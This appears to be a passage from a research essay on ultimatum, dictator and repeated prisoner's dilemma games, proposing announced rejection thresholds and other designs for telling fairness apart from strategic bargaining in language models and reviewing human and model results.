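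In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) found that concern for others did not change with bargaining power. Pairs of ETH Zürich students, playing over the internet, divided work instead of money. They had to share 300 simple additions, or 600 if the responder refused the proposed split. The workloads after a refusal varied by condition, weakening the proposer's bargaining position, weakening the responder's, or keeping the two in balance. For example, when the responder was weak, refusing a split of 30 additions for the proposer and 270 for the responder left them with 270 and 330, so the responder could punish the proposer only by taking on more work too.

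In the 98 completed games, offers and acceptance rates changed with the balance of power, but participants' donations to the Red Cross did not. This supports the assumption behind the offer gap that preferences stay constant while strategy changes. However, even the weak responders could refuse, so the experiment did not test the complete powerlessness that raised offers in the 2008 study. Donations to a charity are also a poor measure of how responsible a proposer feels for the responder.

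A sense of responsibility for the powerless could explain why some models offer more when the recipient can't reject the offer. In tests by Schmidt and colleagues, GPT-3.5 offered powerless recipients over 20 points more than it offered recipients who could reject, and GPT-4 did the same in tests by Polachek and colleagues. The two standard games can't show whether these models were generous to helpless recipients or treated any prompt with a rejection rule as a contest to win.

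Testing intermediate threat levels would help distinguish between explanations. If a model responds both to how much it would lose from a refusal and to the recipient's helplessness, its offers should fall as the threat weakens, then jump up when the threat disappears. If it bargains hard whenever it could lose anything from a refusal, its offers should stay equally low at every threat level above zero. If the word "reject" alone lowers its offers, they should stay low even when the prompt also says that a rejection changes nothing.

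If offers are lowest when the rejection threat is weak but not absent, an agent acting on someone's behalf would treat people with a weak right to object worst. Testing only the dictator and ultimatum games would miss this.

### Letting the proposer choose the rule

In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, Shor (2009) gave proposers $10 to divide and had them first choose between the dictator game and the ultimatum game, in which the other player could refuse the offer. Proposers knew that the other player would learn of their choice. A selfish proposer should choose the dictator game and keep everything, and a proposer with a particular fair division in mind should choose it too, because it guarantees that division.

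When given the choice, 33 of 54 proposers recruited online and 26 of 52 students gave the other player a veto. Proposers assigned to the dictator game gave $2.87 on average online and $2.66 among students, while those who chose it gave significantly more, most often half. We would expect the opposite, since choosing to be a dictator should attract people who want to keep the money.

Shor's explanation is that people value giving others a say, which procedural justice researchers call "voice". In another version, the proposer could keep all $10, and the experimenter would then never recruit a second player. A significant portion of proposers still chose to play the ultimatum game, although nobody would have known if they had refused someone a veto.

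Many of the proposers who granted a veto may have risked little, because they may have planned to offer half, and responders almost always accept equal splits. Concern for the final division alone still makes their choice hard to explain, because they could have made the same division in the dictator game without any risk.

Shor's survey of the participants suggests that fairness means different things in the two games. Ultimatum offers reflected strategic concerns and ideas about fair divisions, while dictator gifts reflected only concerns about fair procedure. If so, subtracting one offer from the other would compare two kinds of fairness. Participants answered the survey after making their decisions, so some answers may be justifications of what they had done.

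A language model could be given the same choice, but the results would need careful interpretation. A model that always splits equally has no reason to prefer either game, and one trained to sound considerate may choose the veto because that seems polite. The model's offers after the choice would be more informative. If it grants the veto and then offers 10, its choice of game has not helped the responder.

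### Announcing what the responder will refuse

In all these experiments, the proposer has to guess which offers the responder will refuse. An experimenter can remove the guesswork with a prompt such as "The other player has written down the smallest amount they will accept, which is 70. They cannot change it. If you offer less, you both get nothing." We call the announced amount the threshold, t. The acceptance curve is then a single step, with probability 0 below t and 1 from t upwards.

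A proposer who understands the rule does best by offering the amount they would freely give as a dictator, if that amount is at least t. Otherwise their best offer is exactly t, unless that deal is worse for them than getting nothing. In the table below, the stake is 100, and the proposer who freely gives 25 is the one with the squared penalty from the earlier calculation.

| Proposer | No veto | t = 10 | t = 30 | t = 55 | t = 70 |
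|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 10 | 30 | 55 | 70 |
| Freely gives 25 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 55 | 70 |
| Dislikes unequal payoffs (β = 0.6, α = 0.6) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| Offers half by habit | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50, refused | 50, refused |
| Selfish, overlooks the threshold | 0 | 0, refused | 0, refused | 0, refused | 0, refused |
| Repeats average human results | 28 | 40 | 40 | 40, refused | 40, refused |

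Thresholds of 10 and 70 are enough to identify the three proposers that are hardest to tell apart in the standard games. At a threshold of 10, the selfish proposer offers 10, while the fair-minded one and the habitual half-splitter offer 50. At 70, the selfish and fair-minded proposers both offer 70 and keep 30, while the half-splitter offers 50 and gets nothing. More thresholds between 0 and 50 would show how much a proposer gives freely, because its offers stay flat until the threshold passes that amount and then rise with it.

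Threat sensitivity is how much an agent's offer changes when the threat changes, measured as the slope of its offers against the rejection threshold. When the threshold rises from 55 to 70, the selfish and fair-minded proposers each raise their offers by 15, so their threat sensitivity is 1, while the half-splitter's is 0. The offer gap would have been zero for both the fair-minded proposer and the half-splitter.

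A fair-minded proposer may prefer getting nothing to meeting a threshold of 70. Keeping 30 while the other player gets 70 has a Fehr-Schmidt utility of 30 − 40α, which is negative when α is above 0.75. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assume, this is true of everyone with a β of 0.6, because α cannot be smaller than β and the only larger values they use are 1 and 4. Such a proposer might offer 50 in protest, which would look the same as the half-splitter's offer.

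A threshold slightly above half avoids this problem. At 55, the proposer ends up only 10 behind, and the deal is worth 45 − 10α, which is positive for any α below 4.5. An experimenter should therefore test both 55 and 70. A model that offers 55 at the lower threshold but 50 at the higher one understands the rule and refuses a bad deal. If it offers 50 at both, it may be splitting evenly by habit or overlooking the threshold.

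Those two causes need more tests, because a fair-minded model that overlooks the threshold also offers 50 every time. Asking the model what it would earn from an offer of 50 when t is 70 would show whether it can apply the rule, and the dictator game with quadrupled gifts would show whether it aims for equal payoffs.

A model might also write 70 because the number is in the prompt, or because it tends to give people what they ask for. In a control prompt, the other player could hope for 70 but have no power to refuse. A selfish model would give nothing and a fair-minded one 50, but a model that copies the number or defers to requests would give 70. The experimenter can also avoid mentioning 70 by saying that the other player will refuse if the proposer keeps more than 30.

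An announced threshold can be combined with a partial refusal. Suppose the threshold t is 40 and a refusal leaves both players with a fraction λ of the proposed amounts. A selfish proposer earns 60 by offering 40, and 100 × λ by offering nothing and being refused, so it should offer 40 when λ is below 0.6 and nothing when λ is above 0.6. A model that calculates its payoffs should therefore change its offer at 0.6, whereas one that reacts to the mere mention of a refusal would keep offering 40 up to a λ of 1.

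Announcing the threshold removes doubt about which offers the model expects to be rejected, but only for this test. A model can follow a stated threshold perfectly and still be bad at predicting what real people will refuse. Its offers without an announcement, along with its estimates of how likely each offer is to be accepted, would show how well it predicts refusals.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by giving up some freedom of choice, because a credible commitment to reject low offers forces the other side to concede. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested such commitments in people before an ultimatum game and found that responders used them, but less than theory predicts. When testing a model, the experimenter can write the responder's commitment into the prompt, so the test does not depend on whether a real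 responder would make it.

### Model experiments with varying responders

Polachek and colleagues varied the stake, and Araujo and Uhlig varied whether the responder was a person or an AI, but in each study a rejected ultimatum offer left both players with nothing. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, came closer to varying the threat. They ran 2,700 games in which language models played both roles with $10, and they assigned each player a greedy, fair or selfless disposition. The six models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

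The responder's disposition works somewhat like a threshold. Yadav and colleagues expected greedy responders to settle for at least 60 per cent of the stake, fair ones for 50 and selfless ones for 40 or less. The proposer could not see the disposition, so its first offer could not depend on it. Refusing an offer only opened another round until the fifth and last, when it left both players with nothing. The threat of rejection was therefore weak in the first round and became a full veto in the last.

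Two fair players always reached agreement, while other pairings often needed more than one round. Greedy and selfless players almost always chose strategies that matched their dispositions but did not reach the shares expected of them. This is a reason to script the responder when testing a proposer, because a model told to be greedy poses a weaker threat than the experimenter intended if it settles for less than it should. The design would become a threshold test if the prompt told the proposer the smallest share a scripted responder would accept.

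### The last round of a repeated game

In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation disappears in the final round without any change to the rules. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes ten-round cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. A player who defects in round 4 may face retaliation in round 5, but no retaliation is possible after round 10.

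Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and in 56.9 per cent of last rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were similar, with 56.3 and 58.9 per cent in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of first rounds and more than 54 per cent through round 9, but in none of the last rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds.

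If we treat the last round as a rough counterpart of the dictator game, Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation looks entirely strategic. The threat was strong enough to sustain a good deal of cooperation with only one round remaining, although a player who reasoned backwards from the end would have defected from the start.

The Claude results are harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. A small offer gap is ambiguous in the same way. A prisoner's dilemma also differs from a dictator game because the other player can still reduce a player's payoff in the last round, so a player who defects may be greedy or may be protecting itself from earning nothing.

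The percentages for some models also come from few games, as each model played between 56 and 616 trials of the cooperation games. With 56 last rounds, a rate of 57 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 70 per cent. Zero out of 56 would be stronger evidence, because it would make a true rate above about 6 per cent unlikely.

Some of the scripted opponents always defect, and others copy the model's previous move. A model that cooperates only with partners who have cooperated would therefore defect against some opponents in the last round and cooperate with the rest, which could produce a rate near 57 per cent. Splitting the last-round results by the opponent's move in round 9 would show whether the Claude models were still cooperating with partners who had cooperated with them.
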